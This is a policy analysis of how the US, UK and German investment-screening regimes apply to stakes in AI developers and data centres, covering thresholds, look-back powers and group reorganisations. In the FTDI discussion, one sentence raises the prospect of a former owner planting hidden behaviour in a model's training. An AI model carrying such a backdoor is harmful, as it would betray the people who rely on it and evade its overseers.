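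BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It did so in a new rule that took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The entry for model weights was part of the old rule, so it should have been removed too. Unless the new rule kept the entry, model weights as such no longer count as a critical technology. They may still count as one for deals agreed before the rescission, because the regulations fix a technology's status at the earliest of several dates, which can be the date a binding agreement was signed.

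An AI developer can still be a TID business for other reasons. A developer that designs its own advanced chips is probably developing a controlled technology. Encryption software can also qualify, although an exception often removes the duty to file. A developer that collects identifiable health information from more than a million users may hold sensitive personal data.

Even then, the rule on access to technical information may not protect the developer's models. The rule covers information necessary to develop or produce critical technologies. If weights are no longer a critical technology, the rule may not cover the methods for training them. A foreign investor could then acquire 9% of a developer and receive regular briefings on its training methods without making a covered investment, provided it gained no board rights, control or say in sensitive decisions.

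AI data centres are generally not covered infrastructure. The CFIUS list includes data centres at submarine cable landing sites, but not ordinary inland campuses, however large. A campus with its own power plant might qualify through a separate entry for the bulk power system. Having export-controlled chips on site probably makes no difference, because the operator uses the chips but does not design or make them.

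CFIUS can still review a foreign takeover of a data-centre company, but only if the buyer acquires a business and not merely property. According to the regulation's examples, an empty warehouse is not a business, but it becomes part of one if the buyer also takes the staff, customer list, equipment and management software. The control rules would therefore not cover a foreign company that builds a new data centre, or one that buys an empty building from one seller and servers from another, then recruits its own staff. Separate CFIUS rules on real estate might apply, mainly near military sites, airports and ports.

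The regulations treat software similarly. They count proprietary software as a business when it is sold with customer lists, branding and a website, but not when it is sold alone. A foreign buyer's purchase of only a copy of a model's weights would probably fall outside CFIUS review, whereas UK ministers could call it in as an acquisition of an asset. Export controls would be the main remaining check in the United States, but they probably no longer have a specific entry for weights.

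### Finding deals that nobody notified

CFIUS has no time limit for acting on a deal, but it must first learn of the deal. In 2025, CFIUS identified thousands of potential non-notified transactions from sources such as public tips, press reports, commercial databases and classified reporting. It investigated 90 of them, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. In two other cases, the parties filed after CFIUS contacted them but before it formally requested a filing. The number of formal inquiries had risen the year before, according to Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*.

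The gap between thousands of deals and nine requests does not show that CFIUS missed important cases, because many of the deals were probably harmless or outside its jurisdiction. But CFIUS does not break down its figures by type of transaction, so they do not show how well it detects gradual transfers. A new board observer or an amended shareholders' agreement at a private AI company leaves much less public evidence than a takeover. CFIUS also issued two formal findings in 2025 that parties had not complied with the mandatory filing rules.

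### Whether one approval should be enough

Suppose CFIUS clears a foreign company's purchase of 40% of a start-up, with control rights. The start-up has 30 employees and sells document-search software. Four years later, it runs thousands of AI chips and has a model that can find and exploit flaws in other companies' software. The investor then buys the remaining 60%. CFIUS's assessment is out of date, but CFIUS has no power to make a new one. In the UK, the same purchase would cross thresholds at 50% and 75%, and Germany also requires a new filing at each ownership threshold.

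However, the timing of a second review would be somewhat arbitrary, because the investor already had control while the start-up's capabilities were growing and would have kept it without buying another share. The new purchase does remove the other shareholders, who might have resisted a transfer of technology or alerted the government. This matters most if the investor's original control was only a veto.

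Investors can reply that they paid for control expecting to keep it and add to it. If CFIUS could reopen a clearance whenever a company became important, foreign backers would face the most legal uncertainty over their most successful investments. They would probably offer less money at the start, and American start-ups would bear part of the cost. CFIUS also benefits from certainty, because it relies heavily on voluntary filings and a weaker safe harbor would give companies less reason to file.

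CFIUS sometimes reconsiders a case. In 2025, it adopted a mitigation agreement after a fresh review of a deal that the President had prohibited, a description that fits Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. But a buyer whose deal has been blocked has every reason to want a new decision, whereas reopening a clearance would take away something the buyer had relied on.

One available compromise is a mitigation term that CFIUS used in 2025, which requires government approval before the foreign buyer increases its ownership or rights. Under such a term, the investor with 40% would need permission to buy the other 60%, despite the exemption in the regulation. The investor would know this before making its first investment, so the loss of certainty would be modest.

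CFIUS can set conditions only to address a national security risk it has found in the transaction. Only about 7% of the notices filed in 2025 led to clearance with a mitigation agreement. CFIUS might have no grounds to set conditions on an investment in a 30-person software company, even though the company could later warrant a second review.

The November 2026 export rule deals with later changes more directly. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the operator starts using them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The duty arises from a change in use, even if nobody buys or moves a chip. A similar duty could apply to foreign-controlled AI developers when their models gain specified capabilities,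 even if the foreign investor buys no more shares. But investors would then have to accept that a clearance might lapse, and the government would need a capability test clear enough for them to know when theirs had lapsed.

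## The United Kingdom: ownership thresholds, group reorganisations and data centres

British law gives an investor less lasting protection than the American exemption. Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, clearance covers a single trigger event. An investor that ministers cleared at 30% can face a second review when it passes 50% and a third when it reaches 75%. Between those thresholds it can usually buy more shares without review, and ministers cannot call the purchase in later.

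### From 26% to 49%

The Act's thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75% apply separately to shares and to votes, so an investor whose shares carry extra votes could cross a threshold with a small part of the share capital. The resolution and material influence tests also apply.

The percentages follow British company law. Shareholders need 75% of the votes cast to pass a special resolution, which can change a company's constitution, and a simple majority to pass an ordinary resolution, which can remove a director. An investor with more than 25% can therefore block a special resolution, one with more than half can pass an ordinary resolution, and one with 75% can pass either.

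Here is how the tests apply to purchases in a company whose work falls within one of the sensitive sectors, assuming that each share carries one vote:

| Change in holding | Is there a trigger event? | Must the buyer notify? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20%, with a first board seat | Yes, if it brings material influence | No |
| 20% to 25%, with a second board seat | No, if the investor already had material influence | No |
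| 25% to 26% | Yes | Yes |
| 26% to 49% | Usually not | Usually not |
| 49% to 51% | Yes | Yes |
| 51% to 74% | Usually not | Usually not |
| 74% to 75% | Yes | Yes |

The largest gap is the move from 26% to 49%, which crosses no percentage threshold. At 26% the investor could already block special resolutions, and at 49% it still cannot pass or block an ordinary resolution if every shareholder votes. The material influence test does not cover the increase either, because it excludes anyone who already holds an interest or right that gives such influence. An investor that can block changes to the company's constitution almost certainly has that influence.

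In practice, companies with many small shareholders rarely get a full turnout, so a 49% holder will usually win ordinary resolutions and can decide who sits on the board. Ministers might argue that the investor's votes now "enable" it to pass resolutions, as the resolution test requires. But turnout changes from one meeting to the next, so a buyer could hardly tell in advance whether it had to notify.

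A company's constitution can affect whether a share purchase is a trigger event. If an AI developer needs 60% of the votes to license its model weights, a shareholder who moves from 26% to 49% gains the power to block a licence, so the purchase is probably a trigger event. A purchase that takes an investor to exactly 50% probably counts for the same reason, since half of the votes can block an ordinary resolution, even though the percentage test requires more than 50%.

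The resolution test does not expressly exclude investors that already hold a blocking power. Read literally, it could make every purchase of extra votes by a 26% shareholder a trigger event, because the shareholder's combined votes still let it block a special resolution. However, under the Act the power must arise "as a result" of the purchase, which suggests that only a new power counts.

Gaining material influence over a company counts as a trigger event only once. If a 12% investor's board seat already gives it influence over an AI developer, the investor can later obtain a second seat, regular briefings on training runs and a contractual veto over model releases. None of these is a new trigger event for control of the company. The same applies to an investor whose influence predates the Act. CFIUS, by contrast, can review new rights of this kind at a company with sensitive technology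 if the investor does not already have control. The British rules are better, however, at catching a later purchase that takes a holding past 50%.

Ministers could presumably close part of the gap by imposing a condition that the investor get approval before buying more, as CFIUS did in 2025, but only if the first purchase already presents a risk.

### Investors who act together

An investor could try to stay below a threshold by dividing its purchases among several companies. The Act therefore treats some interests that others legally own as the investor's. Under Schedule 1, these include shares that a nominee holds for the investor, shares that belong to a company in which the investor has a majority stake, and holdings whose owners have agreed to exercise their rights jointly.

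Such an agreement can be a trigger event even if nobody buys a share. If two funds each own 15% of a data-centre operator and agree to vote together, the Act treats each as holding 30% and as acquiring the other's 15% when the agreement takes effect, so both cross the 25% threshold.

Strategic IDC bought 24.99% of Global Switch in 2018. That stake alone is just below the lowest British threshold, but together with Elegant Jubilee's 51% it exceeds 75%. To combine the two stakes under the present Act, officials would need evidence that the buyers, which shared some backers, had agreed to act together. A written shareholders' agreement would help to prove this, but an informal understanding would be much harder to establish.

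### FTDI: an order three years after the purchase

If a purchase crosses a threshold and ministers miss it, they can use their look-back power, normally within five years of the trigger event and within six months of learning about it. When a trigger event extends over several days, the Act dates it to the last day.

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* gave ministers only six months from its full commencement on 4 January 2022 to call in earlier deals they already knew about, such as Newport Wafer Fab.

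The purchase of Future Technology Devices International (FTDI), a chip designer in Glasgow, also closed before that date. FTDI makes USB bridge chips, which connect older hardware to newer systems, and has about a fifth of the world market for them. A group led by the investment firm Beijing Jianguang Asset Management paid $414 million for 80.2% of FTDI, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Consortium Forced to Sell UK Chipmaker FTDI in National Security Crackdown* (2026). The group's holding company passed the 75% threshold on 7 December 2021, according to Silicon UK's *UK Rejects Chinese Plea Over Divest Order For Scottish Chip Firm*, four weeks before the duty to notify began.

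The government called in the deal in November 2023, almost two years after the purchase. According to Paul, Weiss' *UK Court Confirms High Bar to Challenging Government’s FDI Decisions*, ministers identified a risk that British semiconductor technology and intellectual property might pass to China, and a risk that the owners might use FTDI to disrupt critical national infrastructure. Ministers ordered the holding company to sell its whole stake in November 2024 and had varied the order by mid-December, according to the UK Government's *Acquisition of 80.2% of shares in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2024).

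The holding company challenged the order in court. A judge refused to suspend it in February 2025, and the High Court upheld it on 25 July. Part of the judgment concerned what counts as the government's "awareness" of a deal, according to Ashurst's *High Court rejects second judicial review challenge of NSIA final order*. This mattered because a November 2023 call-in would have been far too late if the minister had already known about the purchase in January 2022.

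The government's win in court did not produce a buyer for FTDI. The company was still Chinese-owned more than a year after the order, according to City AM's *Chinese-owned UK chipmaker still awaiting sale after government order*. The owners had until 7 February 2026 to sell. Two days after the deadline, Li reported in *UK Deadline Triggers Forced Sale of Chinese Stake in Chipmaker FTDI* that the case had moved to a forced sale.

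The eventual buyer, Willow Vision, also needed clearance because its stake would cross the 75% threshold. Ministers approved its purchase in an order that took effect on 1 July 2026, with conditions on payments, communications between the parties and FTDI's activities after the sale. By then the Chinese investors had owned FTDI for more than four and a half years. The UK Government's *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2026) says that Willow "will gain control", so the approval did not itself complete the sale.

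In the published notice, ministers based the new conditions on the risk that someone could use FTDI's past ownership against critical infrastructure that contains FTDI products. They did not cite concerns about Willow's own plans. A change of owner does not alter chips that customers have already installed, or remove what the previous owner learned about them. An AI developer could present the same problem, because a former owner with access to the training process might have planted hidden behaviour in a model, and a forced sale would not remove it.

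A more recent order shows that the power also extends to businesses with no obvious connection to defence or chips. The Chinese company 58.com bought the classified advertising site Gumtree on 30 September 2024, and ministers imposed conditions just over two years later. They were concerned about access to British users' data, according to Travers Smith's *UK National Security and Investment Act* (2026). The law firm infers that 58.com did not notify the deal voluntarily, and that officials may have learned of it from later press coverage. Holding personal data does not by itself put a company in one of the sectors where notification is compulsory. The buyer of an AI company with many users but no notifiable activity could likewise complete the deal without notifying it and face conditions years later.

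The five-year limit may still be too short for some AI investments. For the first deals made after the Act came fully into force, it expires in January 2027 if the buyer had no duty to notify. Those investors bought their stakes at least ten months before ChatGPT was released, when neither they nor officials could easily have judged what the companies might later build.

### A new holding company with the same owners

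Some trigger events leave a company's ultimate ownership unchanged. For example, two founders who each own half of a British AI developer might put a holding company above it before raising money. They exchange their shares in the developer for shares in the holding company, and each owns half of the holding company.

However, the holding company is a separate legal person, and its stake in the developer has risen from nothing to 100%, crossing every threshold at once. If the developer's work falls within the official description of AI, the holding company must notify the government and wait for clearance. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* covers internal restructurings like this even when the ultimate parent stays the same.

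Moving a company sideways within a group has the same effect, because the subsidiary that receives the shares did not hold them before. A transfer upwards is harder to classify. If a parent takes direct ownership of shares that its wholly owned subsidiary previously held, the Act treats the parent as acquiring them. But the parent already counted as holding those shares through the subsidiary, so it is not obvious that its percentage has increased.

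Data-centre groups are likely to face this problem often. An owner may put each site in its own company so that a bank can lend against that site alone, then move the companies under a new parent when it refinances. If the companies do notifiable work, each one that moves is a separate target, even if the group knows of no outside party with an interest in the transfer.

A notifiable acquisition completed without approval is void, so a mistake can be expensive. In the founders' case, the holding company would not legally own the developer. A venture fund that later bought shares in the holding company could find that they gave it no valid claim on the business, unless the government approved the transfer retrospectively.

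Enforcement has been mild so far. In 2025–26, the government identified 42 potential offences of completing a notifiable deal without approval, down from 60 the year before, according to *It’s that time of the year again*, an analysis by lawyers at Linklaters (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026). The government imposed no penalties and asked the companies to show they had taken steps to prevent a repeat.

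### The exemption promised in July 2025

On 22 July 2025 Pat McFadden, then the minister responsible for the Act, announced that he intended to remove the duty to notify "certain internal reorganisations" and the appointment of liquidators, special administrators and official receivers. McFadden (2025) told Parliament that these events had proven "very unlikely to present risk", and that an exemption would reduce the burden on companies and let officials concentrate on riskier deals. He promised secondary legislation "in due course".

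The government has since been slow to act on this promise. It left the exemption out of its formal consultation that summer, so its March 2026 response did not cover it (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The July 2026 annual report again mentioned forthcoming legislation with exemptions for certain acquisitions, but Mitchell and colleagues found it unclear how much of the 2025 plan had survived. Shoosmiths, which reviewed the regime in late summer, describes the plan as a targeted exemption for "genuine intra-group reorganisations" and notes that the government had not yet laid the legislation before Parliament.

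Andy Burnham had meanwhile become Prime Minister. He moved the Investment Security Unit from the Cabinet Office to the business department, which made Jonathan Reynolds the minister who decides cases, according to Mondaq's *Q4 2026* (2026). On 28 September, RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from a defence think tank, said the planned sector changes still needed secondary legislation. The government does not appear to have laid that legislation in October or November. Until it takes effect, companies have to notify reorganisations under the old rules.

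The workload figures support an exemption. The government received 1,324 notifications in 2025–26, almost 16% more than the 1,143 it received the year before and nearly four times as many as Germany received. Ministers called in only 54 notified deals and made nine final orders, down from 17. The only prohibition stopped a Chinese-backed purchase of assets from the company Versarien.

The larger number of filings has also slowed the unit down. It took an average of 11 working days to accept a mandatory notification as complete, up from seven, and the 30-day review period began only after that. A group that wants to move a company between two of its own subsidiaries may therefore have to wait about eight weeks. Cripps' *Why that group restructuring might not be as straightforward as you think* warns clients to expect a delay of a few weeks even in simple cases. The wait can hold up a refinancing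 or funding round that depends on the new structure.

The extra filings do not appear to be all trivial. Ministers called in 4.4% of the notified deals they reviewed in 2023–24, 4.5% in 2024–25 and 4.4% in 2025–26, according to RUSI, so call-ins have grown at roughly the same rate as reviews. If companies had only been adding harmless filings, the percentage should have fallen. But these figures cover every kind of transaction, and internal reorganisations could be much safer than the average.

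The buyer's nationality is only a limited guide to which deals to exempt. In 2025–26, buyers with a link to the UK accounted for 72% of accepted notifications and 52% of call-ins, while buyers with a link to China accounted for 2% of accepted notifications and 30% of call-ins. But exempting every transfer to a British company could also exempt foreign investors, because the direct buyer's place of registration can be a poor guide to who is behind it. FTDI's Chinese investors, for example, had bought it through a UK holding company.

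A reorganisation raises a different concern, because the ultimate owners stay the same and only the chain of companies between them and the business changes. A new company in that chain can expose the business to another country's courts and security agencies. Suppose a British AI developer's Canadian owner inserts a holding company in a third country. That country's authorities could order the holding company to produce information under its control. As the sole shareholder, the holding company could replace the developer's directors until it had a board willing to hand the information over, and one successful order might be enough to obtain the model weights.

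The risk is lower if only a few engineers in Britain can access the weights, because the foreign holding company then cannot produce them on demand, and British law may forbid the developer to send them. The ultimate owner's government may also have had the same power before the reorganisation. The risk is higher when the reorganisation adds a country whose authorities previously had no power over the business, or when the group moves its security staff and access credentials along with the shares.

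An exemption could take account of this by covering only transfers to companies in the UK or in a country already represented in the ownership chain. The Act would allow such a rule, because ministers can define exemptions by the buyer's characteristics. A group could check its structure chart to see whether it qualified. The rule would still miss a transfer of staff or credentials between existing subsidiaries, as would a notification duty that depends on shares.

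An exemption that depended on whether a reorganisation was "genuine" would be less useful. Cripps doubts that the government will exempt every internal reorganisation and suggests that groups may still have to analyse the risk each time. Cautious lawyers would probably keep filing, because wrongly relying on the exemption would make the transaction void.

If the duty to notify were removed, the government might still be able to call in a reorganisation, because the transfer could still be a trigger event. But officials would have to notice it, and transfers between subsidiaries, unlike most takeovers, are usually not announced. The British companies register would show some changes in direct ownership, but often not changes higher up in a chain of foreign companies.

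### Which AI purchases require notification

The UK Government's March 2026 consultation response deals with the kinds of business that fall under the duty to notify. Of the 41 responses it received, 25 commented on AI, more than on any other sector. The Government plans to expand the list of sensitive areas from 17 to 19 but narrow the description of AI.

The government had originally proposed to exclude off-the-shelf AI tools and add some development work, including work that creates or improves an AI system's capabilities or speeds up computation. Some respondents thought this would still cover much routine business. For example, a company that adjusts a bought-in model to sort invoices might have improved an AI system without doing anything that matters to national security.

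The revised description will cover companies that create or modify AI systems themselves. It will exclude the use of non-consumer AI for routine business, the use of AI licensed from others, and certain modifications and tests that are part of normal deployment. Most buyers of businesses that only use AI will no longer have to notify.

The rules will be hard to apply to companies that modify models, many of which take another developer's weights and train them further on their own data. The result may be a customer-service assistant with a slightly more polite tone or a system that finds security flaws in industrial software. Whether a buyer of either company has to notify the government will depend on how the exclusion for routine changes is worded. Respondents asked for a materiality test to exclude minor technical changes. The government accepted the aim but has not yet published the final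 wording.

The government is also reconsidering which AI testing companies the duty should cover. Respondents suggested limiting this part of the rules to sensitive work, such as safety and security testing of frontier models, and the government said it would align the scope more closely with national security concerns. A buyer of a testing company might learn the weaknesses of several developers' models without holding a stake in any of those developers.

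Some respondents wanted thresholds for computing power. The government did not include one in its list of planned changes and did not explain why in its response. A threshold could be based on the number of operations used to train a model, as in the now rescinded American control on model weights, or on the computing capacity a developer has available. Either would give buyers a number to check and would exclude most ordinary businesses.

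A threshold based on the computing power used in training would have gaps, though. A small company can adapt a powerful model with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it, and may not know how much the original developer used. A narrow model for cyber attacks may need little computing power at all. The threshold would work better as an additional test. Buyers would have to notify the purchase of any company above it, and buyers of companies below it would still have to consider what those companies' systems could do.

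Neither approach covers a company that changes after the purchase. If a foreign investor buys 60% of a British software business that only uses licensed AI, the investor has no duty to notify under the AI heading. If the business started training its own models two years later, that would not be a trigger event, and the investor would have to notify only if its stake later reached 75% or it gained a new power over resolutions. Ministers could use the look-back power on the original purchase, but only within its time limits.

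### Data centres of every size

The government is widening the duty for data centres. The new rules will cover all third-party operated data centres, meaning those that an operator runs for other organisations, and certain providers of cloud and managed computing services. They would clearly cover a business like Global Switch. They might not cover a developer that builds a data centre solely for its own models, although the AI rules would probably apply to a purchase of the developer itself.

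Several respondents asked for a minimum size so that the duty would not cover sites of little importance. The UK Government refused because a small data centre can be essential to a critical service, and because a threshold could create "an aggregate risk" if one company or group acquired many sites below it.

The second reason shows why a threshold for each site would be weak against gradual purchases. If the threshold were 20 MW, an investor could buy ten companies that each ran a 15 MW data centre and control 150 MW without having to notify any of the purchases. Under the government's approach, the investor would have to notify all ten. Officials could review the buyer's growing market share each time and intervene at, say, the fourth or seventh purchase.

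The drawback is more filings for a unit that is already taking longer to accept them. A few respondents thought that the government had underestimated the increase. The government kept its original estimates, but admitted that the available data made accurate prediction difficult and promised to monitor the numbers. Data infrastructure was already involved in three of the nine final orders in 2025–26, as Mitchell and colleagues report, and in 27% of the cases that ministers cleared after a full assessment.

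Investors do not have to notify purchases below the ownership thresholds, even though there is no size threshold. An investor could therefore take 20% of every large data-centre operator in the country without having to notify any of the purchases. Ministers could call in the purchases that gave the investor material influence, but they would have to review them company by company.

The duty also does not apply when a company builds a data centre from scratch, because it acquires no existing business. New construction will probably account for much of the growth in British compute. According to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026), the government estimates that the country will need 6 GW of AI data-centre capacity by 2030, about three times the capacity of all its data centres today.

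The Data Centre Covenant, which the Burnham government published in October 2026, may give the government some influence over these new sites. Data centres that qualify as "strategic" can get help with grid connections if they meet tests on energy, communities, the environment, jobs and security. The security test includes higher cyber standards, information-sharing with the government and secure compute for public services. These obligations apply to how an operator runs a site, so they could bind a foreign company that built its data centre without buying a British business, but only if the company wants the government's help. The five tests, as Legal 500 summarises them, do not include a limit on foreign ownership.

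### Energy capacity in steps of 500 MW

The government chose a different approach to accumulation in the energy sector. Its planned rule would require a notification when the generating capacity that a buyer's group controls reaches a total of 500 MW, and again at every further 500 MW. Until the legislation takes effect, the threshold remains 1 GW.

Under the planned rule, a group that bought four power companies, one after another, might have to notify two of the purchases:

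| Capacity bought | Group's total | Must the group notify? |
|---|---|---|
| 400 MW | 400 MW | No |
| 150 MW | 550 MW | Yes, it passes 500 MW |
| 300 MW | 850 MW | No |
| 200 MW | 1,050 MW | Yes, it passes 1,000 MW |

The second purchase is the smallest of the four, but it requires a notification because of what the group already owns. The third is twice as large as the second and does not require one. Officials would review the group again each time it had grown substantially, without receiving a filing for every small wind farm it bought in between.

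Respondents strongly supported the 500 MW steps because they should reduce unnecessary notifications. Some objected to the lower starting point because they feared it could affect small acquisitions and investors' confidence. The UK Government kept both parts of the proposal.

Treating power companies and data centres differently makes some sense. A power company's importance to the grid depends heavily on how much electricity it can supply, so capacity is a reasonable measure of the harm an owner could do. A data centre's importance may depend on a few racks of servers that run an emergency service or hold a developer's model weights, and its size would not show this.

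The planned energy rule would keep the ordinary ownership thresholds, so the duty to notify could apply only if a purchase gave the buyer control of a company through shares or votes. Whether the duty applies would also depend on which companies belong to the buyer's group. Two funds with the same backers that each control 450 MW would fall below the capacity threshold unless their holdings were counted together, which would put them far above it. The government has promised to clarify the definition of a group and to publish guidance on the capacity thresholds, for which respondents had requested worked examples.

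## Germany: a new filing at each ownership step

Germany already uses steps like those in the planned British energy rule, but applies them to an investor's votes in a single company rather than to a group's generating capacity. A foreign investor in a sensitive German business must file with the government when its votes reach an entry level, and again at each of several higher levels. An investor that slowly builds a small stake into three quarters of the votes may have to file five or six times. In the United States, an investor that CFIUS has cleared to take control of a company usually does not have to file again.

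The Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance, which the federal economics ministry applies, sets the ownership steps. Its general rules cover investors from outside the EU. Investors from the European Free Trade Association, such as Norwegian and Swiss companies, have so far counted as EU investors, according to *New EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026), a guide to the latest reforms by the law firm Gleiss Lutz. Stricter rules for arms makers and some other defence businesses apply to all foreign investors, including those from the EU.

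### Entry levels and higher steps

The present system dates from 1 May 2021, when an amendment to the ordinance took effect, the Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Energie's *Siebzehnte Verordnung zur Änderung der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung* (2021). It set three entry levels:

- 10% of the votes in seven categories of company, including operators of critical infrastructure and large cloud services
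- 20% in 20 further categories, including certain AI companies, chipmakers and quantum technology companies
- 25% in any other company

The higher steps are 20%, 25%, 40%, 50% and 75%, but only those above the entry level apply. For a listed type of AI company, the entry level is 20%, so an investor files at all five levels. Reaching a level is enough, so the 50% step, unlike the British percentage test, applies to a purchase that takes an investor to exactly half of the votes.

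Filing is compulsory only for the 27 listed categories. The direct buyer must file promptly after signing the contract, which has no final legal effect until the ministry clears the purchase. Clearance is automatic if the ministry does not open a review within the statutory period. For companies outside the list, the ministry can start a review on its own initiative. Boewe (2026), a lawyer at HSF Kramer, writes in *Reform Of The EU FDI Screening Regulation* that it has five years from signing to do so.

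In its explanatory circular *Runderlass Außenwirtschaft Nr. 2/2021* (2021), the Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Energie said that further purchases were already open to review before it added the steps, and that investors already had to report them in the listed sectors. It added the steps to make this clear, because buyers now faced criminal penalties for completing a deal too early. It also limited reviews to the levels at which an investor's power usually grows. That limit narrowed the ministry's powers, because a purchase from 26% to 30% was probably open to review before 2021 and usually no longer is.

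The steps at 25%, 50% and 75% follow company law, as the British thresholds do, and 25% is enough to block some resolutions. The ministry added 20% and 40% because many shareholders, especially in listed companies, do not vote. If holders of only 80% of the votes vote at a meeting, an investor with 20% has a quarter of the votes cast and one with 40% has half. The 40% step also covers some increases between 26% and 49% that the British thresholds miss.

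At a turnout of 60%, however, an investor would need only 15% to block a resolution. The ministry accepted this could happen but thought it could not justify a lower entry threshold for most sectors. It also left out a step between 50% and 75%, because an investor in that range already has a majority that officials have reviewed.

### One investor's path from 9% to 76%

Suppose an American investor holds 9% of the votes in two German companies and buys more in both over several years. The first is an AI developer that falls within the ordinance's definition. The second runs a data centre large enough to count as critical infrastructure.

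| Change in votes | AI developer | Data-centre operator |
|---|---|---|
| 9% to 12% | No filing | File at 10% |
| 12% to 21% | File at 20% | File at 20% |
| 21% to 26% | File at 25% | File at 25% |
| 26% to 39% | No filing | No filing |
| 39% to 41% | File at 40% | File at 40% |
| 41% to 51% | File at 50% | File at 50% |
| 51% to 74% | No filing | No filing |
| 74% to 76% | File at 75% | File at 75% |

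The investor files five times for the developer and six times for the data-centre operator. In the UK, the same purchases would normally require three filings for each company. If the investor went from 9% to 76% in a single purchase, it would file only once in either country, but officials would see the whole change at once.

Each new filing lets officials consider how the company has changed since the last one. The ministry can also consider future risks, because the legal test is whether a purchase is likely to impair public order or security. For example, it could take into account a model that the developer is still training when the investor reaches 40%.

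But a later review probably cannot undo an earlier clearance. If the ministry prohibited the investor from raising its stake from 39% to 41%, the investor would presumably keep its 39%, much as Nexperia could keep its original 14% of Newport Wafer Fab. To enforce a prohibition, the ministry can restrict the buyer's voting rights or appoint a trustee to reverse the purchase at the buyer's expense.

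### Which AI companies and data centres are on the list

The ordinance's AI category covers only developers and makers of goods that use AI to solve "concrete application problems" (in translation) and can optimise their own algorithms. The goods must also be usable to automate at least one of four activities: carrying out cyber attacks; imitating people to spread targeted disinformation; analysing speech or identifying people remotely for surveillance; and analysing data on people's movements or activities for surveillance. The last two count only if the surveillance is of a kind that could be used for internal repression.

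A developer of general-purpose models would easily meet the misuse condition, because a capable language model can imitate people and help write malicious code. According to the Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Energie, the circumstances only have to make misuse of the product after the purchase seem possible, and officials do not have to show that anyone intends it.

The first part of the definition is harder to apply. A general-purpose model is not built for one concrete problem, and a model with fixed weights does not optimise its own algorithm once training ends. A buyer could argue on either ground that the developer is outside the category. The ministry could reply that the model solves many concrete problems and that training is a form of optimisation. The drafters seem, from the text, to have had narrower products in mind, but a cautious buyer would still file, because wrongly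 deciding not to could lead to criminal penalties. In the same filing, the buyer can apply in the alternative for a certificate of non-objection, and the ministry would consider that application if the duty to file did not apply.

If the developer is outside the AI category, the investor has no duty to file under it at any ownership level. The ministry could review purchases that reached 25%, 40%, 50% or 75%, but it would have to find them itself. Some developers fall within other categories, for example because they design chips or sell AI that defends against cyber attacks.

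Data centres come under the rules on critical infrastructure and cloud services, which both use size thresholds from German cyber security law. For cloud companies, the ministry adds up the capacity that a service uses across all its data centres, even if each site is below the threshold. The ministry explains in the circular that a company could otherwise avoid the rule by dividing its service among many small sites. A small cloud service does not qualify merely because it rents space in another company's large data centre. A company that rents out AI chips over the internet would probably count as a cloud service.

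This aggregation rule adds up the capacity of the company being bought, but not what a buyer acquires from different owners. A buyer could therefore still build up capacity through many small purchases, which is the risk that led the British government to refuse a size threshold.

### Votes held by others

An investor cannot stay below a step by holding its votes through several companies. If it has a large enough stake in another shareholder of the target, the ordinance adds all of that shareholder's votes to the investor's own. For example, an investor that owns 30% of a fund with an 18% stake in an AI developer counts as holding the full 18%, rather than 5.4%. If it then buys 2% in its own name, it reaches 20% and must file. The corresponding British rule requires a majority stake in the fund.

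The ordinance also combines the votes of investors who agree to vote together. If they sign the agreement after buying their shares, the agreement counts as a new acquisition, and the time limits run from the date they sign. The ordinance may also combine investors' votes if the circumstances of the purchase suggest that they will vote together, for instance because the same organisation can direct them all. This could make it easier to combine the votes of buyers with shared backers, such as the two consortia that invested in Global Switch, than under the British rules, which require evidence of an agreement.

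German law goes further for state-controlled investors by presuming that those controlled by the same non-EU government will vote together, although they can rebut this. Substantial state funding can be enough to show control. If two of these investors each hold 12% of a listed AI developer, the ministry can treat them as holding 24% together and open a review. The presumption alone does not require them to file, because the ministry considered it unreasonable to expect investors to predict how officials would judge state control.

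A separate rule against evasion covers coordinated purchases in the same company that would each be too small for review. For example, it would apply if three buyers planned to take 9% each of a data-centre operator so that none reached 10%.

### Board seats, vetoes and information rights

Since 2021, the ministry has also been able to review what it calls atypical acquisitions of control. According to the Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Energie, investors' agreements were increasingly giving shareholders more influence than their votes would suggest. The rule applies when an investor buys votes and also receives one of three things:

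- additional seats or a majority on the supervisory board or in management
- a veto over strategic business decisions or appointments
- rights to certain sensitive information

These rights, alone or together with the votes, must give the investor as much say in controlling the company as the relevant voting threshold would. A foreign company that buys 9% of a listed AI developer and gains a veto over its research plans could therefore face a review as if it had bought 20%, but a single seat on a large board might not be enough.

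The investor does not have to file in such a case. The ministry reasoned that the comparison depends on judgment, so an investor could not reliably assess it in advance. Without a filing, officials may never learn of the rights, as with material influence in the UK.

The rule also covers additional rights only if they come with a purchase of votes. If the 9% investor bought its shares two years ago and now obtains a board majority without buying more, the rule probably does not apply, whereas CFIUS could review some changes of this kind. The German list does not include supply contracts or loans, even if the company could not operate without them.

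### Transfers within a corporate group

The ordinance exempts some internal reorganisations from review altogether, whereas the planned British exemption would only remove the duty to notify. A German transfer qualifies if the same controlling company owns all the shares of every party to the contract and all the parties have their place of management in the same non-EU country.

A test based only on the ultimate owner would exempt many more transfers:

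| Transfer of shares in a German AI developer | German exemption | Test of the ultimate owner alone |
|---|---|---|
| Between two wholly owned subsidiaries managed in the United States | Exempt | Exempt |
| From a subsidiary managed in the United States to one managed in Singapore, both wholly owned | Not exempt | Exempt |
| Between two subsidiaries managed in the United States, one of which has employees who own 2% | Not exempt | Probably exempt |
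| From the developer's two founders to a new American holding company that they own equally | Not exempt | Exempt |

The second and fourth cases show the advantage of the German wording. In both, a company in another country gains direct power over the developer. The fourth could be the first step of a relocation before a sale. The German government can examine this step before an outside buyer appears, if it knows that the developer is on the list.

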